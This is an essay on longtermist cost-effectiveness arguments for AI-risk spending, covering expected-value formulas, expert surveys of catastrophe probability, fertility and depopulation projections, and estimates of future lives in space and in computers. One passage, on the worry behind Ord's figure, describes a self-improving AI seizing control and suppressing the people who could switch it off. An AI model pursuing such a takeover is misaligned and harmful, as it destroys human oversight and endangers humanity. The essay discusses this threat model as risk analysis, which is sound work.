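# Future population size and the case for prioritising AI risk

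## The argument from future lives to AI risk, and its formula

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Extinction is the clearest example, but a permanent worldwide tyranny would also qualify. Existential risk is the probability of such an event. People also use the term for possible causes, such as engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

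Many of the philosophers and donors who rank AI among the world's most important problems do so partly because of how many people may live in the future. If humanity survives, that number may be very large, and a catastrophe would prevent nearly all of those lives. Even a small cut in the chance of catastrophe might therefore do more good than a large and certain benefit to people alive today.

This is a longtermist argument. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) define longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority today. Strong longtermism goes further. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney describe it as the thesis that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today.

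The argument uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with one chance in a thousand of winning $5,000 has an expected value of $5. Someone who goes by expected value will pay up to $5 for it, even though it will almost certainly win nothing. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, also begin with a lottery ticket and then apply the same reasoning to the number of future people. Nobody knows that number, but one can multiply each possible number by its probability and add the results. They add the moral premise that how much something matters does not depend on when it happens.

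### The formula

Suppose that humanity faces a catastrophe with probability p. If the catastrophe comes, nothing of value follows. If it does not, N people go on to live, and w is the average value of their lives. The expected value of the future is then (1 − p) × N × w. An action that lowers the probability from p to p − Δp raises the expected value to (1 − p + Δp) × N × w, and subtracting the old figure from the new one gives

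**value of the action = Δp × N × w**

The original risk p no longer appears in the formula, so cutting a risk from 50% to 49% is worth the same as cutting it from 1% to zero. Each is worth one hundredth of the future. The size of the risk still matters in practice, because nobody can remove more risk than there is, and because a large risk that few people work on is probably easier to reduce by a given amount than a small one.

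If w is 1, the formula counts lives. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill give an example where N is 10^14, or a hundred trillion future lives. Cutting the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is then equivalent to saving a million lives.

Each factor rests on an assumption that the notation makes easy to miss. Estimating Δp requires knowing which actions lower the probability of catastrophe and by roughly how much. A malaria programme can measure its effect by comparing villages that received bednets with villages that did not, but no such comparison is possible for human extinction. Multiplying Δp by N also assumes that humanity will not soon fall to another danger after surviving this one. If later risks are high, most of the N lives will never happen even if this catastrophe is avoided.

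N is an average over very different futures, and large futures dominate it. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 50% credence in there being no future people at all should only halve the estimate, but a 1% credence in a very large future can raise it far more. If the baseline is 10 billion people per century for a million years, adding a 1% credence in a trillion per century for 100 million years raises the estimate a hundredfold.

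Using w means accepting that the average future life is worth living and that creating such a life counts for as much as saving one. The second assumption is part of the total view, on which a population is better the greater its total welfare. People who give no value to creating happy people will set w at zero for nearly everyone in N. The derivation also assumes that the world after a catastrophe has zero value. That seems about right for an asteroid that kills everyone, but it is less clear for a world run by AI systems, since those systems might have lives that matter.

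Multiplying the formula's terms together assumes that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion lives is as good as saving a thousand lives for certain, which many people are reluctant to accept.

### From nuclear war to AI

The astronomer Carl Sagan applied this kind of arithmetic to nuclear war in 1983. He and his colleagues had modelled how smoke and dust from burning cities would darken and cool the planet, and he concluded from the results that a large war could kill everyone rather than several hundred million people. Some commentators held that this made the war only about ten times worse. Sagan (1983) replied in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* that counting only the dead leaves out everyone who would never be born as a result.

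Sagan assumed a static population, lifetimes of about 100 years, and a future of roughly ten million years, which he took as typical for a successful species. That future spans 100,000 successive lifetimes. With about five billion people in each (slightly more than were alive when he wrote), 500 trillion people are yet to live. By this criterion, he concluded, the stakes are a million times greater for extinction than for a war that kills hundreds of millions. He also mentioned other measures of the loss, including culture, science and the efforts of all the ancestors who had contributed to their descendants' future.

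A year later, near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit put the thought in the form that most later writers use. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion more years, so the survivors' descendants could have almost all of human history ahead of them.

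Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future lives lets us quantify Parfit's comparison. Going from peace to the 99% war means a little under five billion deaths. Going from there to the total war means some 50 million more deaths and the loss of the 500 trillion future lives, so the second step is about 100,000 times as large as the first. This holds only if the surviving 1% recover. If they die out over the following centuries, the two wars have nearly the same outcome. Like Sagan, Parfit also gave a reason to prevent extinction that does not depend on adding up happiness. He thought that most of the achievements of the sciences, the arts and moral progress might be still to come.

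Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, derived a rule for action from such comparisons. According to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, he argued in "Astronomical Waste" that utilitarians who add up welfare and are neutral about risk should make existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed, as a rule of thumb, that altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects that rule even for people who accept strong longtermism, arguing that many other ways of improving the future rival risk reduction in expected value. If that is right, avoiding catastrophe is one of several important ways to improve the future, and the formula estimates the value of that one only.

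Nothing in the argument so far is specific to AI. The focus shifted to AI when people began comparing the probabilities of different catastrophes. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave his own estimates for the next hundred years. He put the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from AI that does not share human values at 1 in 10. His total from all sources was 1 in 6, so AI made up more than half of the risk. His estimate for AI was also a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, the danger that had moved Sagan. Ord made these careful judgements before ChatGPT existed, and he warned readers to trust them only to within an order of magnitude.

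Greaves and MacAskill also set out the worry behind his figure. Engineers might build an AI system about as capable as a person, which then improves its own design until it far exceeds human abilities. Whatever its goal, such a system could usually achieve more of it with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. It would therefore have a reason to take control and to remove or permanently suppress the people in its way, and its greater ability would probably let it succeed. Greaves and MacAskill add that even if the system never tried to take control, an authoritarian state that built it first could use it to make its own rule permanent.

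### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 now matches the median answer in a survey of AI researchers. The research group AI Impacts, which has polled the field since 2016, ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median researcher gave a 10% chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high estimates. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to three wordings of the question, 51% of researchers gave the worst outcomes a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave them at least 25%.

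AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. Staff at the companies that build the most advanced systems are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at such venues than they used to. The survey question also combines extinction with the loss of all human power. The formula would treat these separately, since people who have lost all power may still be alive and have children.

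Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the 2023 round's question and reported the criticism that speculative scenarios draw attention away from harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Some evidence suggests that the question brings out a fear researchers would not otherwise mention. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk, unprompted, as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think a catastrophe 10% likely and still worry mostly about faked videos.

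Some insiders give higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within a decade, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about 50%, with no date attached. Marcus Williams of OpenAI, also cited there, reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if governments do not regulate and companies do not slow down together.

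Such figures come from people who chose to speak. Irving gave his in a series of filmed interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledges it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but also that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, International Business Times reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

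Forecasters have disagreed far more than one would guess from these numbers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting contests) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Seven people answered exactly zero. Among the rest, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

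Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their answers centred on 10%, but Kauk thinks they probably echo training data that includes the published polls, so they add little to the evidence and it would be a mistake to use them to break the tie.

All of these are estimates of p, the total risk. The formula uses Δp, the amount by which a particular action reduces that risk, and an expert who is sure about p may have no idea how large Δp is.

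### What a billion dollars buys

Greaves and MacAskill give a value for Δp. Their 2021 working paper, which later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, compares spending on the far future with the best way they can find to help people now. Their benchmark is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000 on average, or 0.025 lives per $100. They assume that this rate holds even for very large sums, which favours bednets in the comparison.

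For AI, they estimate Δp in two steps. Experts at the time tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1–10%. To be cautious, they assume only a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century. They then estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two percentages gives a Δp of 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

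Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence guides such estimates. The 0.1% is well below the figures researchers give in surveys. The 1% has no survey or trial behind it, only the two philosophers' judgement about a field that was then tiny. Open Philanthropy, which they call the only major foundation with a key focus on the subject, was spending under $30 million a year on it. With so little being spent, a first additional $1 billion could plausibly achieve a lot, but a fifth or fiftieth billion might not achieve as much. Greaves and MacAskill say they are not sure their conclusion would hold if the world were already spending a tenth of its income on the long-term future.

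They offer three values for N. The main estimate is 10^24 future lives, which gives weight to futures in which people settle space or minds run on computers. The low estimate of 10^18 assumes a one-in-a-billion credence in a settled solar system and zero credence in anything larger. The restricted estimate of 10^14 counts only life on Earth, with ten billion people per century for a million years. That is a fifth of Sagan's figure, but Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, note that it still means 10,000 future people for every person now alive.

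The table applies the same Δp of 0.001% to each value of N, and then to the roughly 8.2 billion people alive today, counting every life as 1. The last column gives the reduction in risk that $1 billion would have to buy to do as well as bednets.

| Lives counted (N) | Expected lives saved by $1 billion | Expected lives saved per $100 | Cost per expected life | Δp needed to match bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
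| 10^24 (main estimate) | 10^19 | 1 trillion | a ten-billionth of a dollar | 2.5 × 10^-19 |
| 10^18 (low estimate) | 10^13 | 1 million | a hundredth of a cent | 2.5 × 10^-13 |
| 10^14 (restricted estimate) | 1 billion | 100 | $1 | 2.5 × 10^-9 |
| 8.2 billion (people alive today) | 82,000 | 0.0082 | about $12,000 | 3 × 10^-5 |
| Bednets, for comparison | 250,000 | 0.025 | $4,000 | – |

If only present people count, AI safety on these cautious numbers is a respectable use of money, about a third as cost-effective as bednets. Counting future lives as well makes it 4,000 times as cost-effective as bednets on the restricted estimate and 40 trillion times on the main estimate. The amount spent and the effect on the risk are the same in every AI row.

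Greaves and MacAskill run similar calculations for other dangers, and these help to explain why AI came to dominate the argument. On the restricted estimate, $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids saves 0.00003 lives, and $100 spent on health systems to prevent the worst pandemics saves 0.02. Both save fewer lives than the same amount spent on bednets, and only AI safety saves more. But the AI estimate is based on the least measurement of the three. Astronomers can count asteroids and estimate how often large ones hit, while the pandemic figure relies on published risk estimates that range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50.

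Δp matters less to the case than a sceptic might expect, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The following figures count only the 8.2 billion people now alive and assume that every catastrophe kills all of them. If the risk is 10%, the median in the AI Impacts survey, and $1 billion still averts one catastrophe in a hundred, the cost per expected life saved falls from $12,000 to about $120, which is some 33 times better than bednets. If doom is certain and $1 billion is certain to prevent it, the cost is 12 cents, about 33,000 times better than bednets, and Δp cannot rise any further. Counting 10^24 future lives instead of the people alive today multiplies the result by more than a hundred trillion.

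Pessimism about Δp has equally little effect once N is large. The low end of the forecasting tournament puts the total risk at one in a million. If $1 billion removed a hundredth of that risk, the cost would be about $12 million per expected life saved, counting only people alive today, which is very poor value. With 10^14 future lives, the cost would fall to $1,000 per life, still four times better than bednets. The same multiplication applies to increases in risk. If the $1 billion instead raised the risk by 0.001%, perhaps by helping somebody build dangerous systems sooner, the expected loss under the main estimate would be 10^19 lives.

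A modest version of the case needs a much smaller N than any of the three estimates. With Δp at 0.001%, spending $1 billion is as cost-effective as buying bednets once N reaches 25 billion, about three times the number of people now alive. A few more centuries at roughly today's population would produce that many people. The version in which one dollar saves ten billion lives needs the full 10^24.

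## How many people have lived, live now and are projected on Earth

The modest version of the case for prioritising AI risk requires only that the population stay near today's level for a few more centuries, but most demographers expect it to grow for some decades and then shrink. If it keeps shrinking, fewer people may be born from now on than have been born already.

### Everyone born so far

The usual estimate of how many people have ever been born is 117 billion. It comes from *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, which the Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, first published in 1995 and last updated in November 2022.

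No population data exist for more than 99% of human history, so the Bureau estimates past populations. It sets a population for each of 13 dates, starting with two people in 190,000 BCE, and assumes a constant growth rate between each date and the next. It then multiplies the total years people lived in each period by an assumed birth rate. Between 8000 BCE and 1 CE, for example, the population grows from 5 million to 300 million. The average over the period is about 72 million, so people lived about 576 billion years in total. At 80 births a year per 1,000 people, that makes 46 billion births.

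The Bureau chose a birth rate of 80 per 1,000, about twice the highest national rates today, because ancient lives were so short. In a population that barely grows, births must roughly match deaths, and with a life expectancy of 12 years, about one person in 12 dies each year, or 83 per 1,000.

Nearly half of the 117 billion births fall before 1 CE, the period with the weakest evidence. Assuming 60 births per 1,000 for that period would cut the total to about 103 billion. The Bureau thinks its total is more likely to be too low, because assuming steady growth may understate how many people were alive in the earliest period.

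The table also seems to contain an error. An earlier edition by the Population Reference Bureau counted births only from about 50,000 years ago and estimated a total of 108 billion. The current edition starts earlier and puts the population at 2 million by 50,000 BCE. But it lists only 1.1 billion births for the next 42,000 years, which is the method's result for a starting population of two people. Starting from 2 million gives about 11 billion births, which would raise the total to about 127 billion. Either way, the people alive today are 6–7% of everyone ever born.

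### The United Nations projection

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* estimates that 8.2 billion people were alive in 2024. Its central projection rises to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then falls slowly to 10.2 billion in 2100. The report gives an 80% chance that the population will peak this century, up from about 30% in the UN's 2013 estimate.

Demographers project populations with the cohort-component method. They start with the number of people of each age and sex in a country. For each time step, they apply death rates, move the survivors up in age, add the children born to women of reproductive age, and adjust for migration. Most of the long-run uncertainty comes from birth rates.

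Demographers summarise those rates in the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. The UN puts the world's rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. Replacement fertility, the rate at which each generation replaces itself, is slightly above two because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls and some girls die before they can have children. It is about 2.1 in rich countries and closer to 2.2 worldwide.

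The UN projects fertility with a statistical model that combines each country's own record with the experience of other countries. This helps where a country's data are poor, but the choice of comparison countries affects the forecast. *A Bayesian Projection of the Total Fertility Rate of Puerto Rico* (2023) proposes comparing Puerto Rico only with other low-fertility countries, because experts doubt that fertility will converge on replacement level everywhere. The UN runs the model many times to produce a range of possible futures, and the population peaks before 2100 in 80% of them.

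Population can keep growing for decades after fertility reaches replacement level, because the large generations born earlier are still having children. The United Nations expects the number of women aged 15 to 49 to rise from nearly 2 billion to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s. It attributes 79% of population growth up to 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, to today's youthful age structure.

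### The case for an earlier peak

In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) argue that global fertility has probably already fallen below the replacement rate. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. That peak is almost three decades earlier and 1.3 billion people lower than in the UN's central projection.

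Part of the gap comes from newer data. The press account *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports that the UN's central projection puts world fertility at 2.23 in 2026. Recent figures from Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines were lower than the UN had assumed, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also suspect that estimates for some African countries are too high. They put world fertility at 2.19 at most, just under their replacement level of about 2.2.

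The two economists acknowledge that this difference is within the margin of error and that the crossing could as easily fall in 2025 or 2027. In May 2024, Fernández-Villaverde thought that fertility had already fallen below replacement in 2023, according to Omnia's *Suddenly There Aren’t Enough Babies. The Whole World Is Alarmed* (2024).

Chip.pl's *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać?* (2026) reports a comparison of the UN's projections with registered births in 37 countries. Each has more than a million people and, by the UN's own assessment, registers at least 90% of births. These countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. The shortfall was 36.5% in Colombia and 24.1% in Thailand. One possible cause is the UN's correction for unregistered births, which can be too large where registration has improved quickly.

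This is good evidence that the UN projected too many births in those countries, but it covers only a small part of the world. A shortfall of 1.65 million births, or 9.3%, implies that the UN projected about 17.7 million, which is about an eighth of the world total if the comparison covers a single year. The comparison leaves out African countries with incomplete records, where many of the remaining births occur.

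Most of the 1.3 billion gap at the peak must come from different assumptions about future fertility, because the corrections to current data are too small to explain it. Going from 2.23 to 2.19 lowers fertility by under 2%, which would remove something like 150 million people by the 2080s. The UN assumes that very low rates partly recover, and projects that South Korea's will rise from 0.72 children per woman in 2023 to 1.30 by 2100. Chip.pl reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see no such recovery in recent data. South Korea is a partial exception, since its rate has risen for two years, though only to about 0.8.

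Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick fit a statistical model to fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950. They find a downward country-specific trend in 219 of them, and none of those trends is levelling off. They also give an example of how easily fertility can fall. If 15 of 100 women have no children, 10 have one, 60 have two, 10 have three and 5 have four, the average is 1.8. If instead 26 have none, 23 have one, 46 have two and 5 have three, the average drops to 1.3, although about three quarters of the women have as many children as before.

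The earlier peak is within the range the UN considers, since its low-fertility scenario peaks at 8.95 billion in 2053. The number of future lives depends much less on when the population peaks than on what happens afterwards.

### What lasting low fertility does to the total

About 134 million children are born each year, or roughly 3.7 billion in a generation of 27 or 28 years. Suppose that fertility settles at 1.6 and replacement is 2.1. Each generation is then 1.6/2.1, or about 76%, as large as the one before. Future births form a geometric series:

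**3.7 billion × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + …) = 3.7 billion ÷ (1 − 1.6/2.1) ≈ 16 billion**

The series never ends, but it sums to 16 billion births, less than a seventh of the births that have already happened. About three quarters of the 16 billion come in the first five generations, within about 140 years. The sum is very sensitive to fertility near the replacement level. At 2.0 children per woman it is 78 billion, and at 2.1 it has no limit.

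The economists Geruso and Spears (2023) do a fuller version of this calculation in *With a Whimper*. They follow the UN's central projection to 2100, then assume that every country's fertility converges to the same low rate over a few decades. The table compares their results with the simple series. The last column is calculated from their reported shares of past and future births and their figure of 120 billion past births.

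| Lasting fertility rate | Future births if the rate applies from now | Future births in Geruso and Spears |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (South America) | 26 billion | about 35 billion |
| 1.66 (United States in 2020) | 18 billion | about 26 billion |
| 1.5 (Europe) | 13 billion | about 21 billion |
| 1.2 (East Asia) | 9 billion | about 20 billion |
| 1.0 (near South Korea's level) | 7 billion | about 20 billion |

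Geruso and Spears's totals are higher because nearly 10 billion births take place before 2100 on the UN's path. In their main example, with fertility at 1.66 births per woman, about four-fifths of all human births have already happened, and about 30 billion are still to come. The philosopher William MacAskill has calculated that 50 quadrillion more people could live if humanity kept a population of ten billion until the Earth became uninhabitable. His estimate is much larger because Geruso and Spears assume that people go on having as few children as many do now.

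Such a small N greatly reduces the estimated cost-effectiveness of AI safety spending. The simple series at 1.6, plus the 8.2 billion people now alive, gives about 24 billion lives. That is just under the 25 billion at which AI safety spending is as cost-effective as bednets on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures. With 30 billion future births, the upper end of what Geruso and Spears expect in their main example, it is about one and a half times as cost-effective. On the restricted estimate of a hundred trillion lives, which matches Toby Newberry's estimate for humanity on Earth, it is 4,000 times as cost-effective. The philosopher David Thorstad counts the neglect of population dynamics among the mistakes in such calculations.

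### Depopulation as a long-term danger

Geruso and Spears worry that population decline will leave humanity small enough for some other disaster to wipe it out, or too small to sustain a complex modern economy. Either could be nearly as great a loss for the future as an extinction this century. They do not expect the decline to continue until the last couple has one child. They discuss the subject further in their book *After the Spike* (2025). In an interview with Life and Letters (2025), Spears defines global depopulation as a decline in the world's population that continues generation after generation.

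The economic worry is that a shrinking population will make fewer discoveries, which drive rising living standards in many growth models. The economist Charles Jones shows in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) that, in standard models, living standards then stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. Even a society that adopts the best available policy can reach this outcome if it acts too late.

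How soon humanity would become vulnerable is less clear. In Geruso and Spears's main example, births fall to 20 million a year by 2350, a level last seen in the ninth century. But people now live several times as long. With a life expectancy of 80, that many births would mean a population of roughly two billion, about the same as in the 1920s. At the same rate of decline, the population would not fall to 100 million until the 2700s. Humanity has also survived with far fewer people, although those populations had high birth rates and did not have to run a modern economy.

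### Why the population might not keep shrinking

Over several centuries, people may start having more children. The political scientist Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, criticises Geruso and Spears for dismissing the possibility that later generations will want different things. Geruso and Spears's chapter does allow for a reversal, citing a forecast by Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková that gives a 90% chance of fertility staying below replacement until 2300 and a 10% chance that it does not.

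The historical record gives little reason to expect a higher figure. Geruso and Spears find no low-fertility population that has returned to a birth rate high enough to prevent decline and sustained it. The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026) describes their later review of the evidence on policy, which includes Romania's ban on abortion and near-total removal of modern contraception. Births rose briefly, but women did not have more children over their lifetimes.

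Some of today's low fertility rates may reflect women having children later, which lowers the annual figures even if they eventually have just as many. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small recovery for this reason. Weil (2023), in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*, had already argued that fertility in some countries has been low for too long for delay to explain it.

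Even a 10% chance of recovery from depopulation greatly raises the expected number of future lives. If recovery leads to a hundred trillion future lives and continued decline leads to 30 billion, the expected number is about ten trillion, almost all of it from the chance of recovery. This is ten times lower than if recovery were certain, but certain decline would make it more than 3,000 times lower. The estimate assumes that a recovery would last for a million years, which no forecast to 2300 can support.

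On the same numbers, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of fertility recovering is worth around ten times as much as an equal reduction in the chance of extinction this century. Most of the value of avoiding extinction now depends on fertility recovering later. But nobody yet knows how to bring about a recovery, as Geruso and Spears say.

Recovery might not require most people to have more children, because groups with many children make up a growing share of the population. Suppose that 1% of people belong to communities that average three children and keep all of them as members, while everyone else averages 1.6. Total births would fall for about seven generations, to just over a quarter of today's level, then rise and return to today's level about 350 years from now.

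Even at three children per woman, these communities will shrink too if more than 30% of each generation leaves. Their fertility may also fall, as it has almost everywhere else. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think that probably only very religious societies will sustain even 1.8 children per woman, which is still below replacement. They add that AI or a change in the make-up of the population could overturn this outlook.

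The Globe Post points out that if medicine reduced mortality to zero, the population could grow despite low fertility. With fertility at 1.6 and no deaths, it would still level off at about 24 billion, the 8.2 billion people now alive plus the 16 billion still to be born. In the formula, longer lives would therefore raise w, the value of each life, but would not change N unless people also had more children.

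Digital minds, which would run on computers and have welfare that matters morally, would also remove the limit on N, if such minds are possible. Their number would depend on the available computing hardware and energy rather than on the human birth rate.

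## How many lives could exist in space or in computers

Most estimates of how many people could live beyond Earth, or on computers, multiply how long humanity and its descendants will last by carrying capacity, the largest population that the available resources could support. If a life lasts about a century, the number of lives is the number of centuries times the population.

In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) estimates the number of future lives if people stay on Earth, fill the Solar System, fill the Milky Way, or spread to other galaxies. He then repeats the calculation for digital minds. He counts "human-life-equivalents" because humanity's successors may no longer be human after millions of years, and he assumes that this unit will still make moral sense.

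### Staying on Earth

Newberry first estimates how long humanity would last if it faced only natural threats. He uses a 2019 study by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, which is based on the roughly 200,000 years that Homo sapiens has already survived. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending the species each year, its chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, that chance would be about 10%. The natural risk is therefore probably lower still, and humanity could expect at least 87,000 more years. The fossil record suggests a longer span, since mammal species typically last between one and ten million years. Newberry uses one million years, or 10,000 centuries.

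He uses a population of 11 billion, which the UN projected for 2100 at the time. The product is 1.1 × 10^14 lives. Using other evidence for the duration, he gets estimates from 10^13 to 10^16 lives.

Humanity could destroy itself much sooner, but Newberry replies that this risk can lower the million-year estimate by at most a million years, while the chance of surviving longer could raise it by hundreds of millions. A 90% chance of early self-destruction would cut the expected duration to a tenth. But a 1% chance of lasting the billion or so years that the Earth stays habitable would add ten million years, ten times the original estimate.

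His argument for the population figure is weaker. He calls 11 billion conservative because most published estimates of the Earth's carrying capacity are above 4 billion and some are in the hundreds of billions. But carrying capacity is only an upper limit, and if birth rates stay low, the population will shrink no matter how many people the planet could feed.

### Filling the Solar System

In the second scenario, people settle the Solar System up to its carrying capacity. Newberry assumes that the settlement lasts between one million and five billion years, the upper limit being roughly the time the Sun has left. He treats every duration in that range as equally likely, so the average is 2.5 billion years. This is generous, since it implies only a 2% chance that the settlement ends within 100 million years. Spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude instead would reduce the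 average to about 590 million years, lowering the estimate by a factor of about four, which is a small difference by the standards of these estimates.

Newberry assumes that population scales with available energy. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth, so he multiplies his 11 billion people by two billion and gets about 20 quintillion (2 × 10^19). Over 25 million centuries, that gives 5 × 10^26 lives, which he rounds to 10^27.

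He considers this highly conservative, and for energy it is, since each person would have about 20 megawatts, over ten thousand times what people use on average today. Building material is scarcer. The whole asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms, or 120 kilograms per person, so the settlers would have to take planets apart to house everyone. At 1% growth a year, 11 billion people would become 20 quintillion in a little over 2,000 years, which is short on this timescale, but people would have to keep wanting large families throughout.

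Newberry notes that spacecraft have already visited much of the Solar System and that no known law of physics rules out settling it. This is evidence that people could eventually settle it, but much weaker evidence that they will, or that they would fill it. However, his argument requires very little credence in that scenario. At one in a million, it still contributes 10^21 expected lives, and at one in a billion, 10^18, which is Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate.

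### The energy budget of a digital mind

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Newberry assumes that a computer could support a mind on the same power and asks how many such minds the available sunlight could run. For the Solar System the calculation goes as follows:

- The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts.
- One per cent of that is 4 × 10^24 watts.
- At 20 watts each, this power runs **2 × 10^23 minds at once**, about 24 trillion times the number of people now alive.
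- Over 25 million centuries, those minds live 5 × 10^30 lives of a hundred years each.

Newberry rounds the total to 10^30. Running the minds faster would not change this total much, because a mind that runs a hundred times faster uses about a hundred times the power.

One percent of the sunlight reaching Earth is about 1,700 trillion watts, enough for 85 trillion minds at 20 watts each. Newberry reports 140 trillion because he divides by 12 watts in a footnote, although he uses 20 in the text. With either figure, the total over a million years is about 10^18 lives.

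Nobody can currently build a digital mind that runs on 20 watts. A common estimate is that emulating a human brain would take 10^18 operations per second. El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, performs a little under twice that many using about 30 megawatts, so one emulated person would need about 17 megawatts on today's hardware. That is nearly as much power as each biological settler has in Newberry's scenario for the Solar System. To reach 20 watts, engineers would have to make computers almost a million times more energy-efficient.

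By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which is proportional to the temperature and is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. If each operation erases one bit, a computer could in principle perform 10^18 operations per second on about 3 milliwatts, several thousand times less power than a brain uses.

### The Milky Way and the reachable universe

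For the Milky Way, Newberry multiplies the Solar System's population by the number of stars, which is at least 100 billion. He assumes such a civilisation would end no later than star formation does, about ten trillion years from now. He averages over the possible durations, then halves the result to 2.5 trillion years to allow for vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in empty space itself that would destroy everything in its path.

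As evidence that people could leave the Solar System, he cites the two Voyager probes, which were launched in the 1970s and have left it. Even at Voyager's speed, a craft could cross the galaxy in less than two billion years, a short time compared with 2.5 trillion years. But Voyager carries only instruments, and a settlement ship travelling at that speed would have to keep its cargo working for tens of thousands of years just to reach the nearest star.

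The arithmetic here is also wrong. Twenty quintillion people per star times 100 billion stars is 2 × 10^30 people, but Newberry gives 10^25 and uses that lower figure for every other galaxy too. The table compares his published totals with what his method gives when applied consistently, using 4 billion galaxies in the last scenario, as his text does.

| Scenario | Biological lives, as published | Biological lives, recalculated | Digital lives, as published |
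|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 5 × 10^40 | 10^45 |
| Reachable universe | 10^45 | 2 × 10^50 | 10^54 |

The mistake exaggerates the ratio of digital minds to biological people. With the published population figures, that ratio is a billion to one in the Milky Way. With the corrected figures, it is about 10,000 to one, the same as in the Solar System.

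The last row depends on how much of the universe anyone can reach. The space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light leaving Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years and calls everything within it the affectable universe. This region contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can now observe lie inside it.

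Spacecraft travel more slowly than light, which greatly reduces the volume of space they can reach. A craft that maintains half the speed of light reaches half as far as light would, and so an eighth of the volume. At a tenth of the speed of light, it reaches a thousandth of the volume.

*Eternity in six hours*, by Armstrong and Sandberg, argues that a civilisation already spread across the stars could send probes to every reachable galaxy using only modest energy and resources. According to a LessWrong summary of the paper, the probes could reach 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light and 4.13 billion at 99% of it. Ord's figures imply about 2.5 billion and 19 billion at the same speeds. Part of the gap may arise because the expansion of space slows a craft that does not fire its engines again. Ord notes that this can cut the craft's range by as much as half, which leaves an eighth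 of the volume.

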